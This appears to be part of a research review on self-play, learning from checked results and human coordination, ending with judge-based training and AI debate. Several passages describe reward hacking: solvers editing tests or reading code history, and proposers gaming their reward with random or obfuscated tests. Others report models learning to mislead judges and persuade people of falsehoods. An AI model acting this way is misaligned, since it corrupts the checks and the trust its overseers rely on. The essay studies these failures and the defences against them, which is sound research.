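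Several later papers accept parts of both positions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that the current method mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve, and considers it unlikely that such training could unlock advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows this range but can expand it if training continues long enough. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the range was still shrinking after 450 steps, but that may have been too few. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what the model can already do. This is consistent with both the models' success on tasks they learned in stages and their failure on problems far beyond their ability.

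### Copying answers that passed

Researchers also disagree about how much of what models learn carries over to unfamiliar tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* trained models on a card game and a visual navigation task, then changed the rules or the scenes. Models rewarded for correct results coped with many of the changes. Models fine-tuned on example answers got worse at the changed tasks, as though they had memorised the original rules.

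Critics think this outcome depended on how the experiment was set up. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the fine-tuned models in the original study had no long worked solutions to learn from, and that a later study with similar results trained its models for a relatively short time. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that ordinary fine-tuning can generalise as well as or better than reinforcement learning if the training examples are suitable.

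The amount of data may also explain part of the difference. During reinforcement learning, a model may write many answers to every problem, while a fine-tuned model is often trained on only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same number of correct answers, and fine-tuning generalised much better than before. When both had the same total number of attempts, fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning. It did better still when the answers came from a careful mixture of sources instead of one larger model.

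This weakens the claim that imitation always produces memorisation. It gives much less support to the idea that imitation can work without information about outcomes. The correct answers have to be identified before a model can copy them, and in these experiments they are identified by checking, just as copying only the winners' moves in chess requires knowing who won.

### Beyond mathematics and programming

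Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" is the broadest version of the claim that learning from consequences will take AI systems beyond human ability. Maths and programming are favourable tests of this claim because a program can check the consequences quickly. The evidence from these fields supports a more modest claim, that training on checked results can improve a model considerably without new human demonstrations, but the model's earlier training on human data still strongly affects what it can learn.

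Yue and colleagues don't regard their findings as a refutation. The models they studied received a verdict on a single answer and couldn't revise it. Citing Silver and Sutton, Yue and colleagues suggest that agents that interact with their surroundings over many steps might have new experiences and learn from them. The software-repair system is such an agent. However, Wei and colleagues gave it only one attempt at each test problem, so its higher scores could come from greater reliability, new abilities or both. Its training also depended on real software, which contains decades of other people's experience.

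### When wrong answers pass

Even a perfectly consistent checker may accept a wrong answer. Suppose a program is meant to recognise prime numbers, but the tests cover only 2, 3, 4, 9 and 11. A program that returns "yes" for 2, 3 and 11 and "no" for everything else passes them all. Training on the checker's verdict makes the model more likely to write such programs. Absolute Zero's hidden examples make this harder, because the solver can't pass them just by listing the answers it has seen.

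A model that can run commands has more ways to cheat. It might edit the tests, so Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before scoring a repair. It might also look up the original code in the project's history, a loophole already found in SWE-bench evaluations, so they delete the history before the solver starts.

Self-set tasks also let the proposer exploit its own reward. In the software-repair system, a valid bug that the solver fixes with success rate s earns the proposer 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and some fail. If all succeed or all fail, its reward is −0.8. Very hard bugs are therefore risky for the proposer. With eight attempts per bug and a true success rate of 5%, all eight fail 66% of the time. Wei and colleagues calculate that the proposer does best with a success rate of around 20%.

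The proposer could reach that rate with a test that ignores the solver's work and passes at random one time in five. If the system required tests to give the same result every time for the same answer, the proposer could base the result on a scrambled version of the solver's code, which would still make it unpredictable which answers pass. If the system also protected the tests, the proposer could put the random behaviour in the program itself and make the code too confusing to repair. In each case, the proposer would earn close to its maximum reward and the solver would learn nothing useful.

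A proposer can cause a similar problem by sticking to one kind of task. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can keep adding digits until the success rate reaches the target. If the solver improves a little, the proposer can add more digits, and neither learns anything else. Any proposer that can adjust one source of difficulty can do this, including the one in Absolute Zero.

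These strategies come from a theoretical analysis, and Wei and colleagues did not report that their model had discovered them. They think even a very capable proposer might miss them if it doesn't understand its situation. Such strategies wouldn't work in Go, where a player can't get a better result by making the game meaningless, because neither side writes the rules and one side's gain is the other's loss. Wei and colleagues therefore expect extensive self-play in a zero-sum game to lead to superhuman play, given enough computation. For self-set tasks, they instead recommend basing the tasks on varied real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

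## Games with partners, several players or human customs

In a zero-sum game between two players, a policy that holds up against the right opponent holds up against everyone. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Suppose x and y are such policies, and u(x, y) is the first player's expected result. The second player's result is then −u(x, y), and no other policy y′ can improve it, so

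u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y) for every y′.

The first player can therefore use x against a stranger and expect at least the equilibrium result, which is an even score in a balanced game. The stranger's mistakes or odd habits cannot lower that expected result and may raise it.

This safety disappears in games with a partner. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 point if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and nothing otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but a driver who has learned to keep left gets nothing with a partner who keeps right.

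Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program takes a branch that guarantees it 3 points and gives it 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it takes a branch that gives 8 points if the human plays perfectly but only 1, the worst possible score, if the human makes a mistake.

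### Nine equal levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers.

In self-play, the program learns to match itself. It settles by chance on one of the nine better levers and scores the full point in every training game. Two programs that trained separately choose the same lever one time in nine, so they score 1/9 × 1 = 0.11 on average. They would have scored 0.9 with the tenth lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can pick out from the rules alone. A program trained by self-play never chooses that lever, since it can always score 1 with a copy of itself.

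Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, pairs the learner with a copy that sees the game under different labels. If φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, the learner looks for the policy π that maximises the average over φ of

J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where J is the expected score and π¹ and π² are the two partners' parts of the policy. Here φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so one partner's third lever may be the other's seventh. Each of the nine now earns only 0.11 in training too, and the learner chooses the tenth.

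Other-play is for partners who have never seen each other play. In a town where everyone pulls lever 3, a learner can identify the lever from a single demonstration. If the learner initially considers the nine levers equally likely, that demonstration provides log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of information. Any number of self-play games provides no information about the town, because all nine levers give a reward of 1 when copies play together, whatever the townspeople do. The stone game with two possible rules is the reverse case, because only a recorded winner could distinguish the rules.

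Self-play also cannot teach a learner which side of the road to drive on, because simulated traffic works equally well whether every car keeps left or every car keeps right. The learner has to observe the local drivers or be told the law.

A learner could get the missing information from the results of games with the townspeople. It would find the right lever after five games on average if it tried the nine levers with them one at a time. Self-play lacks contact with the people whose custom matters, and demonstrations are one way to provide it. Demonstrations are often safer than trial and error, which would be a dangerous way to learn which side of the road to drive on.

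### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colours or numbers of their cards, and score up to 25 points by building stacks of cards in order. Partners who know each other well can give a hint an extra meaning, such as "play your newest card".

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods and then paired agents that had not trained together. The base method was SAD, the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time. For other-play, they shuffled the colours of the cards. In two of the four methods, the agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable.

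| Method | Score with its own training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the middle column are almost identical, so they did not predict the differences in the right column. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

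The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. The test was small, but the other-play bot did better without needing any human games. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Programs may therefore play well together because they share habits that people don't have.

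Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Finding them is computationally hard in general, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead used *k-level reasoning*, in which each level learns to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried a version of this, but their separately trained agents scored less than 3 points when paired with each other. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and reported competitive scores, including with a bot standing in for a human player.

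### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate for 20 points. One kind of agent learned by self-play, and a second learned by playing with a population of other agents that were also learning. A third started in self-play and gradually switched to playing with a model that imitated people. The researchers had about 16 recorded games between humans for each kitchen. They used half to build the imitation model and half to build a separate model for testing.

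The third agent therefore used demonstrations to get a realistic partner, and results to learn how to play with that partner. In simulation it did better than the other two agents and better than an agent that simply imitated people.

Sixty people then each played with one agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). The differences were smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

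Those habits were sometimes very rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually relied on everyone going round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The human model may have helped only because it was an erratic partner, in which case any varied set of partners would have done as well. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a population did not solve the problem. But the agents in their population learned together and shared a single network design, so they may not have varied much.

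Later methods tried to create more variety without human data. Strouse and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play (FCP) in 2021. It trains a pool of separate self-play agents, keeps their weaker early versions, and then trains a new agent to play with all of them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case where this fails. A person who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes, but the FCP agent keeps adding onions, which produces a worthless mixed soup. The agents in the pool had all learned to maximise the score by making onion soup, so none resembled this person. The paper's solution is to add partners with different preferences, even if these lead to lower scores.

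*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a more encouraging result for CoMeDi, a method that prepares an agent for a variety of conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi's agent was the only one of four to score above 3.25, the average people reached with an expert human partner. The result is barely significant (p = 0.045) and comes from one small kitchen, where a limited set of conventions may cover most of what people do.

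### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the *no-press* version they can't exchange messages, so they can cooperate only through their moves. One player can support another's attack, but the support works only if it matches the attack exactly.

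In a draw, the players share one point according to how many centres they hold, so a player can still gain only if others lose. But with more than two players, this no longer makes an equilibrium policy safe. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each point at one of the other two. If two point at each other, they get half a point each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets a third of a point. Anna and Ben pointing at each other is an equilibrium, and so is Anna and Carl pointing at each other. If Carl has learned the second equilibrium but the others play the first, he gets nothing whatever he does.

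In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, DORA considers a set of candidate orders, uses its value network to estimate an equilibrium among them, and trains its networks on the result, much as AlphaGo Zero trains on the results of its search.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but could still be beaten. DORA only approximated an equilibrium, so it lacked some of the safety of an exact one, and a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.

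In seven-player Diplomacy, the results depended on who else was playing. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score 1/7, or 14.3%. The agents included DipNet, which was trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*), and SearchBot, which uses networks trained on human games to search one turn ahead.

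| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA had learned much about strategy, since it did well among agents of DipNet's kind. It scored below average among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting point were also bad partners for each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can reach any of several incompatible equilibria, most of which people don't use.

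The agent initially trained on human games used almost the same learning method. Self-play then improved it greatly, and it still played well among human-like players. In this experiment, the human games seem to have mattered mainly by placing the agent near the right equilibrium, and self-play then taught it to play well there.

### Adding a pull towards human play

Starting from human play may not be enough, because an agent can drift away from human customs as it trains. The best version in 2021 avoided this by keeping its human-trained move suggestions fixed throughout self-play and stopping training early.

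Agents' language can also drift during self-play. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained agents to imitate people negotiating how to divide some objects, then rewarded the agents for the deals they got. When both agents kept learning from their conversations with each other, their messages diverged from human language, since the value of a deal doesn't depend on what the words mean to anyone but the two agents. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

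Their own solution changes what the agent tries to maximise. They first train a policy τ, the *anchor*, to imitate people. Self-play then looks for a policy π that maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ).

The first term, u(π), is the agent's expected result given how the others play. The second is a penalty for departing from human behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the analysis of imitation. The weight of the penalty is λ. If λ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, it is close to pure imitation.

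The effect is easiest to see at a single decision. Let Q(a) be the expected result of action a, and treat these values as fixed. The best policy is then

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

If two actions have the same expected result, their exponential factors are equal and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do. Suppose 99% of people keep left, though keeping right would work equally well if every copy of the agent did it. The agent then follows the anchor and keeps left 99% of the time. Its partner in self-play does the same, so keeping left soon gives better results than keeping right.

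If the actions differ in value, the results can overrule the anchor. The agent prefers b to a when

Q(b) − Q(a) > λ · ln[τ(a)/τ(b)].

In the earlier chess position, 50% of players fall into a trap and 40% find the right move. With λ = 0.1, the agent prefers the right move once its expected result exceeds the trap's by 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.022. If the right move is 0.3 better than every alternative, the agent plays it 93% of the time. The anchor can therefore keep the agent to human conventions, such as which side of the road to use, without making it copy people's blunders, provided that λ is small enough.

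The new Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, uses several values of λ. It predicts the other players by treating them as a mixture of types, some of whom stay close to human habits while others care more about their results. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it accounts for human customs without being tied to human choices.

In tests against a mixed group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. DORA scored 13%, and an agent with a human start but no penalty scored 15%. The researchers then ran 200 games, each with one program and six people from a group of 62. One version of Diplodocus averaged 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The other averaged 26% and ranked third. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%, about what an average player would score.

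The margins of error are large, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The tournament also didn't clearly separate Diplodocus from a simpler agent trained, as in Overcooked, to play well against a pure imitation of people. That agent scored 23% with people but only 18% in the tests against programs. The researchers think it learned to rely on mistakes that the imitation makes more often than people do.

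### Driving without human data

Driving should be a hard case for self-play, because drivers constantly depend on each other's customs. Yet Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without any human driving data in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres, at 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

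The driving policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set new records on three independent benchmarks. In recorded real-world scenes, where the surrounding traffic replayed the movements of human drivers, it did better than the best earlier systems. They also report that it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents in simulation. This is strong evidence that a learner can acquire most of the skill of driving among people without copying anyone.

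However, people still gave the agents a good deal of guidance by writing rules instead of demonstrating. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Gigaflow's reward had nine separately tuned terms. They argue that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, so the reward has to rule these out. A map that marks each lane's direction, together with a penalty for driving against it, teaches the agent which side of the road to drive on without any demonstrations.

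Gigaflow also varied the training conditions and the simulated drivers' behaviour. This probably helped for the same reason as other-play, because a policy that has to cope with many kinds of driver can't rely on a private convention with one of them.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow's policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure comes from a self-play evaluation, in which the other cars follow the policy too, so it is weaker evidence of safety in human traffic than it might seem. Hanabi agents also did very well with their own training partners. The recorded scenes are a better test of whether the policy can handle people, though recorded drivers don't react to it. The same paper describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software and a modified training process, but the resulting policies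 did not reach the same performance.

Such a policy is also hard to use on real roads because the simulator gives it exact information about its surroundings. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any sensors on a car could provide this, and proposes training on simple camera-like images instead.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from playing with copies. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a driving policy that controlled one car in mixed traffic with a version that also controlled up to ten of the cars around it. The self-play version trained for twice as many updates but had no consistent advantage in six tests. This suggests that in driving, unlike in Go, a learner may not need an opponent that improves along with it. The finding isn't evidence for imitation, because both versions learned from results.

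### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data it takes to replace a carefully tuned reward. Their agents get only +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained an anchor policy to imitate a small amount of human driving, then penalized the agents during self-play for departing from it.

Their penalty is λ · KL(τ ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two policies used in Diplomacy. The Diplomacy penalty mainly discourages an agent from doing things that people rarely do, while this one mainly discourages it from neglecting things that people often do. Ordinary imitation minimises the divergence in this same order, so the penalty amounts to imitating the anchor in the situations the learner reaches. This is close to DAgger, with the anchor in place of the human driver.

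The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes where the other road users followed their recorded paths. For comparison, they included SMART, a system trained by imitation and then fine-tuned on its own simulated driving.

| Training method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
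| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The policies also did much better than their anchors, so self-play had corrected some of the anchors' mistakes. Serious crashes also became rarer. In a comparison of two policies, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a speed change of more than 15 miles per hour for the policy trained without an anchor, compared with 2.0% for the policy trained with one.

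The improvement is smaller if one also counts leaving the road, which became about twice as common with an anchor. Some of the improvement may come from slower driving. Agents without an anchor finished their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for agents with one, and a penalty for speeding might have had part of the same effect. "No human data" isn't quite accurate for the self-play agents in the table, because the simulator took their starting positions and destinations from recordings of real traffic.

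The anchor did make the driving look more human. On a standard measure of realism, the score rose from 0.680 for plain self-play to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and more data didn't raise it further. The imitator, SMART, scored highest at 0.755, but it had more collisions than self-play with an anchor.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some agents directly among the recorded human drivers, with only one car learning. These agents had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of the recorded scenes, fewer than any policy in the table, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when all the cars were copies of the agent. The results of driving among people can therefore teach an agent to fit in with them, but training with recordings that never react may leave it less prepared for drivers who do.

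Researchers disagree about whether to anchor self-play to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human traffic as its reference because policies that only maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation losses keep self-play from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no demonstrations, and instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards, goals and ways of moving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map, which contains the road layout but no information about local driving customs.

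The objection to anchors is strongest where human habits are bad and λ is large, because the policy then departs from those habits only for a large improvement in results. The objection matters less for customs such as keeping left, where there is nothing better to discover. Cornelisse and colleagues' policies still had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 most difficult scenes, and nobody has yet tested them with drivers on a real road.

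## Contests decided by a judge

A simulator can detect whether two cars have collided, but no rule or program can establish which of two essays on housing policy, pieces of career advice or plans for a new hospital is better. Developers can still turn such tasks into contests by asking a person or a model to choose the winner. Two copies of a learner each write an essay, the judge picks one, and training makes essays like the winner more probable. The judge is an overseer who doesn't have to show the learner how to write, but whose opinion decides every result. This overseer is still fixed if their judgment doesn't improve as the learner does.

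Suppose two untrained language models debate whether a city should cap rents, and both produce random words. The judge can still name a winner, but because the words have nothing to do with rents, the verdict can't contain any information about rent caps beyond what the judge already believed. If the judge tends to favour longer texts, the longer text wins. The contest therefore doesn't satisfy the premise that nobody's opinion enters into the result. A learner can find out only about the judge from a thousand of these debates, whereas a thousand random games of Go would teach it something about Go.

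### Judging instead of demonstrating

A judge may still be more useful than a demonstrator, because judging often takes less skill. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Most people couldn't control its joints well enough to make it do one, but they can see whether it succeeded.

A learner with such a judge can become better at the task than the judge is, but only while the judge can recognise the improvement. If one of two answers contains a flaw that the judge can't see, the verdict will depend on something else, such as style.

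### Random errors and shared errors

A judge who is sometimes wrong can still provide a useful signal. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the judge picks the right one with probability q, whichever that is. Each verdict then gives 1 − H(q) bits of information about the right answer, where H is the entropy formula used earlier for game results. A judge who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits per verdict, and one who is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03.

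Repeating a judgment reduces random errors. If 101 judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

As with votes among copies of a model, collecting more verdicts doesn't remove errors that the judges share. Suppose the judges are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a false answer sounds more plausible. They are still right 60% of the time overall. With 101 verdicts per question, the majority is almost always right about the first group and almost always wrong about the second, so training on the majority's verdicts would reinforce the false answers.

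### The judge's preferences as the rules of a game

Some training methods explicitly treat a judge's preferences as the rules of a game. Two examples for language models are Nash learning from human feedback and self-play preference optimisation (SPPO). Two copies of the model answer the same prompt, and the answer that the judge prefers wins. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′. Since P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, the guarantees for zero-sum games apply. The goal is a policy π* that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

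P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every π.

This approach can handle preferences that no set of scores could represent. For example, a judge might prefer short answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to funny ones, and funny answers to short ones, each with probability 70%. If scores determined these preferences, short answers would have to score higher than themselves. The equilibrium policy gives each kind of answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

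In its idealised form, SPPO changes the policy in each round by

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₖ)),

where P(y ≻ πₖ) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the current policy, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model can give either a careful answer that is right or a confident answer that is wrong, and the judge prefers the confident one 60% of the time. If the model starts with equal probabilities and η is 1, each round multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^0.1, or about 1.11. After 50 rounds, the model gives the confident answer 99% of the time. A model that only imitated the judge's choices would give it 60% of the time.

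Unlike SPIN, preference-based self-play doesn't stop once the model matches the overseer's demonstrations, but it rewards any change the judge prefers, whether or not the answer is better. If the judge prefers confident answers, for example, the equilibrium is to always give the confident answer, and a model that learns to do this shows the method working as intended.

### More convincing without being more correct

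People can't judge millions of contests, so developers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. They may also use a language model as the judge. Training then favours answers that score well, including some that the judge overrates. After a while, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured scaling laws for this over-optimisation in 2022. Later researchers found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, as Zhou notes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). Zhou also cites Wen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their evaluators.

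In Zhou's own experiment, a small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Self-play raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

If a is the share of correct answers, the judge accepts a total share of

a · (acceptance rate for correct answers) + (1 − a) · (acceptance rate for wrong answers).

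In one run, self-play raised the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 0.651 to 0.906 and left the rate for correct answers almost unchanged from 0.964. Before self-play, 20.9% of answers were correct, so the judge accepted 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.72 of all answers. By these figures, before training each verdict carried about 0.08 bits of information about whether an answer was correct. Afterward it carried less than 0.01 bits, so training had removed most of the signal the learner was learning from.

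Judges from the Llama and Gemma model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play. A panel that accepted an answer only if judges from three model families agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. The fault lay in the judge's verdicts rather than the training method. When Zhou used the same method to reward answers that matched the correct ones, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's verdicts did not become more inflated.

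The most effective remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the learner's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. However, this gives up much of the advantage of judging over demonstrating, because a judge that can solve the problem could also have demonstrated the solution.

These results come from an artificial setting in which Zhou stopped the learner from writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When models could reason, their accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate learner has less room to exploit its judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that language models are easy to exploit when they judge maths answers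 without examples.

### Adding an opponent

An opponent who benefits from pointing out flaws might help the judge notice them. Irving and colleagues used this idea in *debate*, which they proposed as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a judge, who chooses the winner. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport or hear every argument about both places, because the debate follows one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle.

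The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge, H, can only do calculations whose length grows as a power of the length of the question, q. On its own, H can answer the class of questions called P. If one debater supplies a solution for H to check, the class becomes NP. With more turns, Alice has a winning strategy if

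∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

which means that she can make a first statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement x₂, and so on, until H decides in her favour. If the number of turns can also grow as a power of the question's length, debate covers PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows in this way, however long the solution takes.

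A weak judge can settle a large question, such as how many prime numbers there are up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, say 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above 50. Bob points out that the 11 is wrong. Alice then splits that half again, and after about seven steps she has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and find that 91 is 7 × 13. A dispute over the number of primes up to a billion would take about 30 steps to settle.

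Two Go programs can also debate who should win from a position by playing on, and a novice can judge the debate by counting the score. Irving and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems take the form of a two-player zero-sum game.

The complexity result also assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If Bob can't count primes either, he has to guess which half contains the error, and his chance of guessing right seven times in a row is 1 in 128. Lying is then much easier than refuting the lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) partly addresses this. For problems with a suitable debate protocol, it shows that the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. It is unclear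 whether arguments about housing policy can have such a protocol.

Irving and colleagues themselves raise other doubts. A judge may stick to what they already believed. Some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, which a debate about one point may not combine correctly. Training could also cycle if both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that starts lying again.

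"AI Safety via Debate" tested such a contest on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

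This experiment also qualifies the conclusion about random debaters. The judge was far more accurate with random pixels than the 10% expected from guessing, because the debaters couldn't fake the pixels and the judge had already learned from labelled images how to interpret them. Neither condition holds for random words about rent caps.

### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, but a tool showed the judge which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, they used *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judges chose the right answer at these rates:

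| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Assuming the human judges' errors were split equally between the two answers, debate raised the information in each verdict from 0.03 to 0.47 bits. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard a single consultant.

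*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), however, reports that language models persuaded people of false claims as easily as true ones when those people had little confidence in their initial answer. The paper suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as models become more persuasive.

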